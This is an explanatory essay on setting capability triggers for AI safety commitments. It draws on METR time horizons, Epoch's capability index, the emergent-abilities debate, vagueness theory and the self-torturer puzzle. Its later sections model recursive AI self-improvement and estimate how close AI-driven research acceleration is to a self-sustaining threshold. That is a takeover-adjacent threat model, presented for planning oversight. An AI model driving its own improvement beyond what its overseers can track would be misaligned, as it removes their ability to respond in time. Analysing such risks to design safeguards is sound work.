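# Setting triggers for action when AI capability rises smoothly

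## What a trigger is, and why a smooth trend makes one hard to set

AI developers, governments and organisations that study AI risks often plan to change course once AI reaches some level of capability. For example, a developer promises to strengthen security once its models can help someone make a biological weapon, or a research group resolves to move its staff to another problem once AI systems can do a week of programming on their own. These plans assume that the ability will arrive on a particular date, but it often develops gradually. A system succeeds at the task one time in ten, later one time in three, and later most of the time if a person checks the result, so there is no particular day when the plan's condition becomes true.

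A *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. It is the "if" half of an *if-then commitment*, a promise of the form "if we observe this, we will do that". A safety goal that a company publishes and grades itself against can be useful, but it is not a trigger if no finding obliges anyone to act. A *level trigger* fires when a measured capability reaches a set value, called the *cut point*.

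The cut point is easy to confuse with the *danger point*, the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible without new safeguards. People choose the cut point, usually without knowing exactly where the danger point is. The cut point has to be low enough that the safeguards can be ready before capability reaches the danger point.

### Who uses triggers, and what for

In September 2023 Anthropic built its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy around if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, for example in biology that could help someone make weapons, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). Governments have since begun to require developers of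 the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Research groups and funders can use if-then commitments less formally, by agreeing now to stop paying for a kind of work once AI does it well enough.

One purpose of a trigger is to commit oneself in advance. A company that has just trained a powerful model has money and pride at stake in its release, so that is a bad time to decide how much safety work the release needs. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as an internal "forcing function" and says it had some success. To meet its own standard, the company developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

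A second purpose of a trigger is to coordinate with others, and Anthropic reports much less success with this. It had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. Governments moved slowly, and Anthropic found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", unsure whether its models had passed the thresholds or only come near them. It introduced the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. An organisation can choose to treat an ambiguous result as a crossed threshold, but it cannot expect a competitor to do the same.

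Triggers also save attention. A group that worries about some future capability would otherwise have to reopen the argument with every new model, but a trigger lets one person check a number while everyone else gets on with their work. This may be the largest benefit for a small organisation, though it depends on having a number worth checking.

### Two continuous measures of capability

Researchers normally test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score at the end. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and no single one has questions both easy enough to register GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described this problem when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed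 a way around it, which was to rank every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for some it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the AI system on over a hundred tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, it has the form

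chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%.

The name misleads people. The hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the system works alone; AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was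 about twelve hours at 50% success and only a little over one hour at 80%, so someone who had resolved to act "when AI can do a day's programming" could argue either that the trigger had been met or that it hadn't.

The second measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), one score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Its method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, the theory puts the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item on a common scale. In the version that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied to AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

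score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how tightly the benchmark's tasks bunch around that difficulty. It is the same curve as METR's, except that METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch and Epoch infers it from the pattern of scores. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Take an invented benchmark with α = 2. A model two units below its difficulty scores 2%, and models at successive one-unit steps above that score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%.

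Nobody observes *C*, *D* or α directly. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values that best reproduced all of them at once. Models can be compared even if they have not taken the same tests. If X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, the fit can compare X with Z. The data cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, because shifting or stretching every value together leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two reference points by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that absolute values "are meaningless by themselves" and that only differences between models carry information. A cut point of 160 on this scale therefore has no inherent meaning, just as a cut point of 20 degrees on a thermometer has none.

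### The trend

The table gives dated values of both measures. The ECI figures are those Epoch AI listed on its site in early September 2026, and the time horizons are METR's estimates.

| Date | Model | Time horizon at 50% | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | – | 142.7 |
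| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | 150.0 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 17 hours | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 162.5 |

Comparisons down the columns need some care. GPT-5's horizon comes from METR's original set of tasks; METR (2026) then moved to a larger set and revised many of its estimates. The 17-hour figure comes from a chart that Globaia, a site that presents data on global trends, draws from METR's figures. It exceeds the 16 hours up to which METR considers its current tasks reliable. Globaia also gives an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That number does not belong in the table, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which changes old scores. GPT-4 scores 122 in the version where 174 is the top score. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November,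 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so the frontier may have moved again since.

Even so, the shape of the trend is clear. METR compared several curves for the models of 2019 to early 2025 and found that an exponential, which grows by a constant factor each period, fitted the time horizon much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI frontier sped up in 2024. Since September of that year, the frontier has risen in a straight line, at a rate Epoch AI estimates to be 14 points a year.

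The exponential and the straight line are compatible because a fixed gain in ECI corresponds to a fixed multiple of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates, *C*, closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), with the horizon proportional to exp(3.69 × *C*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their original scale, and Epoch later rescaled this gap to 20 points. Five points of ECI are therefore 0.21 units, and exp(3.69 × 0.21) is about 2.2, so a five-point gain roughly doubled the time horizon. Epoch AI gives the same rule of thumb for the period of the index's launch.

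The method probably does not create the smoothness, at least for the ECI. Ho and colleagues gave their model only scores, without release dates or information about computing power, and the capability estimates still rose in a near-straight line when they plotted the estimates against time.

### Releases sample the trend

People outside a developer see only a step in capability at each release, not the curve itself. In Epoch's September table, thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) set successive records between September 2024 and June 2026, roughly one every seven or eight weeks. The largest step, from o1-mini to o1, was 6 points. No other step exceeded 3.2 points, and a typical one was about 2.

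A large jump in measured capability can mean that progress was sudden, or only that nobody published a measurement in between. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, from Anthropic's public releases alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old pace. He thinks the data on internal models that METR obtained for a November 2026 report made that argument untenable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of those models had finished training between July and October without being released. A level trigger that relies on public models will therefore fire late, by as long as the developer kept the relevant model internal.

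### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether AI progress is "smooth" often mix up three questions, each with different evidence: whether capability jumps, whether its consequences jump, and whether anyone could detect either kind of jump.

On broad measures, capability has not jumped much. Even the 6-point step to o1, which arrived in three months, amounts to about five months of progress at the later trend rate. But broad measures are averages, and Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Danger points usually concern a narrow skill, such as virology or breaking into computer networks, and a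 steady average is only weak evidence that the narrow skill is rising steadily.

The consequences of AI can jump even when capability rises smoothly. Epoch notes that the outcomes people care about need not be linear in a capability index just because the index rises linearly. Suppose that a system for running online fraud gets a little cheaper and a little more convincing every month. For a long time it costs more to run than it brings in, so hardly anyone uses it. Once it costs slightly less than it brings in, running a thousand copies is profitable. A leap in capability can also change little for years because nobody has put it to use.

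The way capability is measured can also make a smooth trend look uneven. The invented benchmark above rose from 12% to 88% over two equal steps of capability, then to 98% over the next. Someone who followed only that benchmark would have reported a breakthrough and then a plateau, though the underlying ability rose evenly. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes the general point that a score is an observation that depends not only on the model but also on the test version, prompting, computing budget and marking method. Measurement can also hide a real jump. If a model's true horizon jumped from 20 hours to 200, METR's current tasks could not reliably show the difference. The absence of visible jumps is therefore good evidence of smooth progress only within the range that the tests can measure reliably.

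### Four difficulties

The first problem with setting a level trigger on a trend like this is that any threshold looks arbitrary. An ECI of 160 is about seven weeks of progress beyond 158, with no other obvious difference. When the trend reaches 160, anyone who finds the trigger inconvenient can ask why it wasn't set at 162, and that will be hard to answer.

Habituation, in which people respond less to a change because it comes in small, repeated steps, makes this worse. When a new record comes every couple of months and adds two points, no single release seems like the time to stop and do something expensive. People may also compare each model with the previous one, when they should compare it with the models they had in mind when they made the plan.

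Even people who agree on the cut point may be unable to agree on which model passed it, or in which month, because estimates on both measures have error bars. The only exceptions are the two ECI scores that Epoch fixes by convention.

The last difficulty is late detection. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and some models go without a result for far longer. In August 2026, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, among the models without a time horizon. Once there is a measurement, somebody has to accept the result, and then the safeguards have to be built. On Globaia's chart, METR's horizon doubles every 129 days. At that pace, if the response came six months after the crossing, the horizon would have grown to more than two and a half times its value at the cut point.

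## Whether natural thresholds exist after all

A *natural threshold* is a point where the world itself changes sharply, such as the freezing point of water. People can find such a point instead of having to choose one. If AI capability had a natural threshold, a trigger set there would not be arbitrary.

A natural threshold could arise in three ways. Measured capability could jump, so that no model ever scores within some range of the scale. Capability could rise smoothly while its consequences change from harmless to harmful within a narrow range. Or the process that produces progress could change, for example because AI systems begin to drive their own improvement.

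### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers started from inventions that looked sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and found a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then calculated how early each new record arrived compared with the old trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump put the measure 95 years ahead of the old trend.

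Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress on the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large, meaning worth at least a hundred years, and robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to plainly break with it. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Jumps are probably rarer in technology at large, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

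Sudden jumps are less evident in AI. Chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. Nor did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet arrived in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) will be different. The group finds none convincing but calls the question open.

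This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a year of past progress represents a much larger change in AI than in shipbuilding. If METR's time horizon doubles every 129 days, a jump equal to one year of progress multiplies it by seven, and a jump equal to ten years multiplies it by more than 300 million. AI Impacts' method would not count the one-year jump, yet a sevenfold increase between two models could easily exceed what a company's safeguards can handle.

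Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure used and the growth curve expected, so a threshold found in the data can depend on earlier choices. Nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but never by more than ten years' worth of progress if one expects hyperbolic growth.

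### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities once seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. The dispute over whether they did began in 2022 and mostly concerns models that are now long obsolete, but it is still the most careful study of the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews it. In one early example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if performance stayed near random up to some critical scale and then rose well above it, and they listed 137 examples. If dangerous abilities had reliably appeared at a known scale, a limit on training compute would have been a natural threshold.

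*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring created the jumps. Suppose an answer has four digits and earns a point only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 6%. At 80% per digit it scores 41%, and at 95% it scores 81%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the score seems to jump suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

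Later work supports only part of this. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests that scored two exam benchmarks by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Performance still turned upward abruptly once the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level.

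*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) may reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained the same small model many times from different random starting points, with 200 to 250 runs at each size on tasks such as counting, according to Berti and colleagues. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had failed, with few runs in between. The clusters remained under a continuous score, but the chance of landing in the successful one rose smoothly with size. Averaged over many models, a rising chance of success looks like gradual improvement. That would also explain why Sun and Wang, whose work the survey covers, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks when they compared thousands of public models.

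A company trains a frontier model once or a few times, not 200 times, so a new model may have an ability that its predecessor lacked even though the probability of a run producing that ability had been rising for years. Nobody has shown this directly at the frontier because repeating the experiment there would cost too much. The possibility is still a reason to expect some surprises in narrow skills while broad indices keep rising in a straight line, with contested exceptions such as Claude Mythos Preview.

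### Smooth progress with sudden consequences

Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, like the scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues treated as a distortion. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, for example. If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, an AI system that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. An increase of less than two percentage points in per-step reliability can therefore turn a system that fails most of the time into one that people can depend on.

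People who expect dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly often argue like this. The arithmetic is right, but it makes the change look more abrupt than it is. Going from 98% to 99.9% cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.1%, a twentyfold improvement. If each new generation of models halved the error rate, starting from 2%, successive generations would complete the task 13%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88% of the time. That is fast, but anyone who tested every generation would see it coming. The example also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never notices one. A system that caught and repaired half its errors would be one generation ahead of this schedule.

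Chess is the other favourite example. In the popular version, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%, while programs improved at a steady 50 Elo points a year. Elo is the rating scale that chess players use. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 382 points, and 10% means trailing by 382. The computer therefore has to gain about 763 points, and at 50 points a year that takes 15 years. Ten years of such progress would leave the grandmaster with a score of 34%, which is a disadvantage but not a rout. For the reversal to take only ten years, programs would have to gain 76 points a year. If "win 90%" means outright wins, with draws in the remaining games, the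 expected score is 95% and the full reversal takes 20 years.

So the claim is wrong by at least half, but the general point still holds. The likely winner changed even though ratings rose without a large jump.

METR's figures allow a similar estimate for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is roughly ten times as long at 50% success as at 80%, so raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 80% takes about a tenfold increase in the horizon. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% takes about three times as many doublings, so the horizon must grow more than a thousandfold. At one doubling every 129 days, that takes nearly four years, provided the curve keeps its shape. Success on a single task probably rises faster, because the curve averages over many tasks of the same length that models learn at different times.

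Usefulness can also rise faster than success rates. When Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not conclusively above zero, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). One influential study found that AI made them less productive. In the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a much smaller speed-up would be a large change in about a year, and the ECI trend shows no comparable break.

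Whether any of this amounts to a threshold depends on the lead time, which is how long the planned response takes to put in place. A switch that takes four years is sudden for a government that needs five years to pass a law, but not for a company that can tighten its security in six months. The fastest switches probably occur where a system competes on cost, as in the earlier example of online fraud, because copying a profitable system is quick.

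### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in 2025 that AGI is not a critical point of this kind. At the time, commentators were debating whether OpenAI's o3 model already qualified as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and its use changed the world at once.

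In their view, AGI has neither property. No particular level of capability has special significance, so nobody can observe when AGI arrives. The economic effects will take decades, because firms have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a technology, as they did with electricity and computing. On catastrophic risk, they distinguish *capability*, which belongs to the system, from *power*, which depends on what people allow the system to do. A capable system remains a tool if it has no authority to act. They conclude that if a company declares it has built AGI, nobody needs to do anything differently.

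Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2026 that serious people now claim AGI has already arrived, while others put it a decade or more away. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts, which was useful as a general direction when AI was far from it, but today's systems are inside the cloud. A trigger set for "when we reach AGI" would therefore fire on different dates depending on who was judging.

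The argument from slow adoption seems weaker for safety. Reorganising an economy takes decades, but a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. The distinction between capability and power only helps while people withhold the power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for one exception, which is AI systems improving themselves without limit. They doubt this will happen, because progress in AI depends on computing budgets, real-world data and researchers who tend to herd around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, that such a process might have sudden effects, and that early warning of it is important. Toner asks anyone who predicts a phase change to name the specific milestone that will cause it, and the first on her list is a similar process, fully automated AI research and development.

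Automated AI research is a better candidate for a natural threshold than AGI because the objection about adoption largely doesn't apply to it. The work takes place inside a few companies that build the tools themselves and can start using them the same week. But the change may not come at *full* automation. I. J. Good, a mathematician, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Acceleration depends on the strength of the feedback loop, and a loop that still has people in it could already be strong enough.

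### When improvement feeds on itself

Suppose that one unit of improvement in AI's ability to do research leads to *r* further units in the next generation of models. Those lead to *r*² units in the generation after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, each unit of progress eventually grows to two in total. If *r* is 0.9, it grows to ten. As long as *r* stays at 1 or above, a single improvement keeps generating others and the total has no limit. This makes *r* = 1 a natural threshold, because nobody chose the number and progress behaves differently in the long run on each side of it.

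| *r* | Total after five further generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 6.0 | no limit |
| 1.05 | 6.8 | no limit |

The difference takes a long time to show. After five generations, a loop that will eventually die out (*r* = 0.95) has produced 5.3 units, and one that will keep growing (*r* = 1.05) has produced 6.8. If a generation takes six months, this gap takes two and a half years to appear, and measurement error could easily hide it.

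Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a more detailed version. His "reproduction number" resembles the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number passes 1, the growth rate of a small improvement passes smoothly through zero, so there is no sudden change. The crossing also doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. In his basic model, a company can speed up progress by hiring more researchers and buying more chips without changing the number. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the self-improvement loop has passed the threshold.

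The loop may also span more than one company. Suppose each of two developers turns a unit of its own progress into 0.7 further units of its own and 0.4 units at its rival, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each would correctly report a reproduction number below 1 for its internal loop, although the number for the two together is 1.1.

### An estimate from September 2026

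Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs in their model if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they take to be about 1 because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency, which they estimate from Epoch AI's data at about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). The third is how much each additional ECI point increases research effort, for which they say they have "almost no evidence".

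So they calculated how large that last number would have to be, and got 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer version made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the real figure, they spread the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% a point, or an *r* of a little under 0.6, which is below the threshold.

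The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. In a METR survey, technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the current figure. If engineers gained all of the fourfold speed-up over the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been increasing.

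The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. One of the estimates they list is tenfold a year, not threefold. Using it in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, a fourfold speed-up in engineering would produce less than four times as much research, because experiments also need computing power. "Probably below 1, and rising" is a fair reading of this evidence, but I'm not sure enough that the value is below 1 to base an expensive decision on it.

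Passing the threshold might also matter less than it sounds. The loop can weaken once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, for instance, can double its efficiency only once more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also think acceleration could stay narrow, with rapid gains in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and much slower gains elsewhere. On the other hand, an *r* of 0.9 is below the threshold but still multiplies progress by ten.

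### What each would give someone setting a trigger

A jump in measured capability would solve the problem of arbitrary triggers. If the best score went from 150 to 170 in one release, triggers at 155, 160 and 165 would all fire on the same model, so the choice among them wouldn't matter. But nobody can plan around a jump without knowing where it will come, and it gives no warning. The possibility of a jump is mainly a reason to test every new model for the specific dangerous skill, including models that the developer keeps internal, and to have safeguards ready before the test.

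A switch in consequences gives a region of the scale to stay below and suggests what to measure. On the 100-step task, a system that gets 96% of steps right completes the whole task only 2% of the time, so someone who tracks only whole-task success may conclude that the danger is remote. If they also track the error rate per step, they can see that halving it five more times will raise success to 88%, and count back from there by the lead time. This works only if people understand which steps the dangerous task requires and where the steep part of the curve lies.

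The feedback threshold is the only one whose value nobody has to invent, but it is the hardest to observe. Companies could make it easier to observe by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, as Cunningham and colleagues ask, and by measuring how much each new model speeds up research. Because improvements spread between companies, somebody would have to pool the figures. Even then, a trigger at *r* = 1 would fire too late, because nobody could see the crossing when it happened. A cautious planner would act earlier, perhaps at 0.8, but would then have to justify choosing that value over others nearby, such as 0.85.

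## Whether an arbitrary line can be justified

Without a usable natural threshold, someone has to choose the cut point, and any choice will look arbitrary. This arbitrariness is a much weaker objection to setting a cut point than it sounds.

### The argument against every line

Suppose a company plans to add expensive safeguards once its models reach 160 on the ECI. A critic might argue as follows:

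1. A model that scores 130 is safe to release without the new safeguards.
2. If a model is safe to release, so is a model that scores a tenth of a point higher.
3. A model that scores 200 is not safe to release.
4. So the danger builds up over many steps, and no single step is the one at which to act.

These claims contradict each other. If each of the 700 tenth-of-a-point steps between 130 and 200 leads from a safe model to another safe model, the model at 200 is safe too, and the company never has to act. If the model at 200 is dangerous, at least one step led from a safe model to a dangerous one. The critic can truthfully say that nobody can *tell* which step it was. That doesn't justify doing without a cut point, though it is a good reason not to wait until the danger is visible.

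Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides (fourth century BC). One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs an ordered series, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a term that applies at one end but not the other. Applying "safe to release" to a scale of capability meets all three conditions.

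The paradox also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if a model that scores 200 is dangerous, and lowering the score by a tenth of a point never makes a dangerous model safe, then GPT-2 was dangerous. A company that justifies continuing because each step is small would have to accept the same argument from opponents who want to shut everything down.

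### What the accounts of vagueness imply

A vague word, such as "tall", "old" or "safe", has no clear boundary. Most philosophers who study vagueness think the premise that one small step never changes whether such a word applies is at fault, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but that nobody can find out where they lie. On this view, one particular step leads from a safe model to a dangerous one. The theory includes a "margin for error" principle, under which people can know that a model is safe only if slightly more capable models are also safe. So nobody can know that the most capable safe model is safe. Someone who has to act should therefore stop early, while the models are still clearly safe. The main objection is that it's hard to see how everyday use of a word like "heap" could fix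 a boundary down to the exact grain, and even supporters of the theory grant that it seems implausible.

Supervaluationists think that ordinary usage leaves the meaning of vague words open, so there are many acceptable ways to make them precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose people could reasonably put the end of safety anywhere between 155 and 170. Then it is true that a model at 150 is safe and false that a model at 175 is, while "a model at 160 is safe" is neither true nor false. It is also true that safety ends at some step between 155 and 170, since every acceptable line falls there, but it isn't true of any particular step that safety ends there. A company may therefore choose 160 without claiming that the number follows from the meaning of "safe", but it may not choose 175. Critics object that the borderline range is also vague, so 155 is no easier to defend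 as the start of that range than 160 is as the end of safety. A planner can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a number away from the edges of the range.

Another family of theories treats truth as a matter of degree. Suppose "this model is safe" falls evenly from completely true at 155 to completely false at 170. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, if A is truer than B, then

truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B)

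This range contains 150 steps of a tenth of a point, and each lowers the degree to which "safe" is true by 1/150. Each instance of the small-step premise is therefore more than 99% true. That would explain why the premise is so persuasive and how 150 tiny losses can add up to the whole difference between safe and dangerous. This approach suggests a graded response, with somewhat stricter safeguards at each stage. But some decisions don't come in degrees. A company either publishes a model's weights or it doesn't, so someone still has to decide how safe the model must be. Critics also ask what could justify one exact degree of truth over another. Collins's *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* nevertheless suggests that this approach may do best, because the other two leave vague words with borders that nobody can defend.

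None of these theories accepts the small-step premise as completely true, and none forbids drawing a line. The choice among them matters less for AI than for heaps, because most of the uncertainty about AI isn't about the meaning of words. A company could define "dangerous" precisely, as raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by at least one percentage point, and still nobody would know which model first met the definition. Leaving a margin therefore makes sense even if epistemicism is wrong about language.

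### A disaster made of worthwhile steps

A better argument for the critic is that every step may seem worth taking when the time comes, even if some step does make the models dangerous.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. In the description by Philosophy, et cetera (*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2011), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the dial up by one setting, and she can never turn it down again. Every turn looks like a good deal because she gains a lot of money and can't feel the change. But at setting 1,000 she has $100 million and is in unbearable pain, and she would gladly give back all the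 money to return to 0, so her preferences are circular.

An AI developer can be in a similar position. Each new model brings in revenue and helps with research, and seems about as risky as the last one. Unlike the self-torturer, a developer can withdraw a model from service, though it can't recall weights that it has published. But its position is worse because it doesn't know how dangerous the most capable models would be, while the self-torturer knows how the highest setting feels.

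One reply is that each step does some harm, even if it is too small to feel. In a version of this reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, which Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, which is evidence that the next one hurts slightly more. Philosophy, et cetera's *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) likewise argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague.

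If the harm is graded, she can calculate where to stop. Suppose the pain at setting *n* is as bad for her as losing $200 × *n*². The turn from 249 to 250 then adds pain as bad as losing $99,800, and the turn from 250 to 251 adds pain as bad as losing $100,200. Each turn earns her $100,000, so she should stop at 250, even though the turn to 251 would feel no different from the one before. By 500 the pain has cancelled out everything she has earned, and at 1,000 she is $100 million worse off than when she started.

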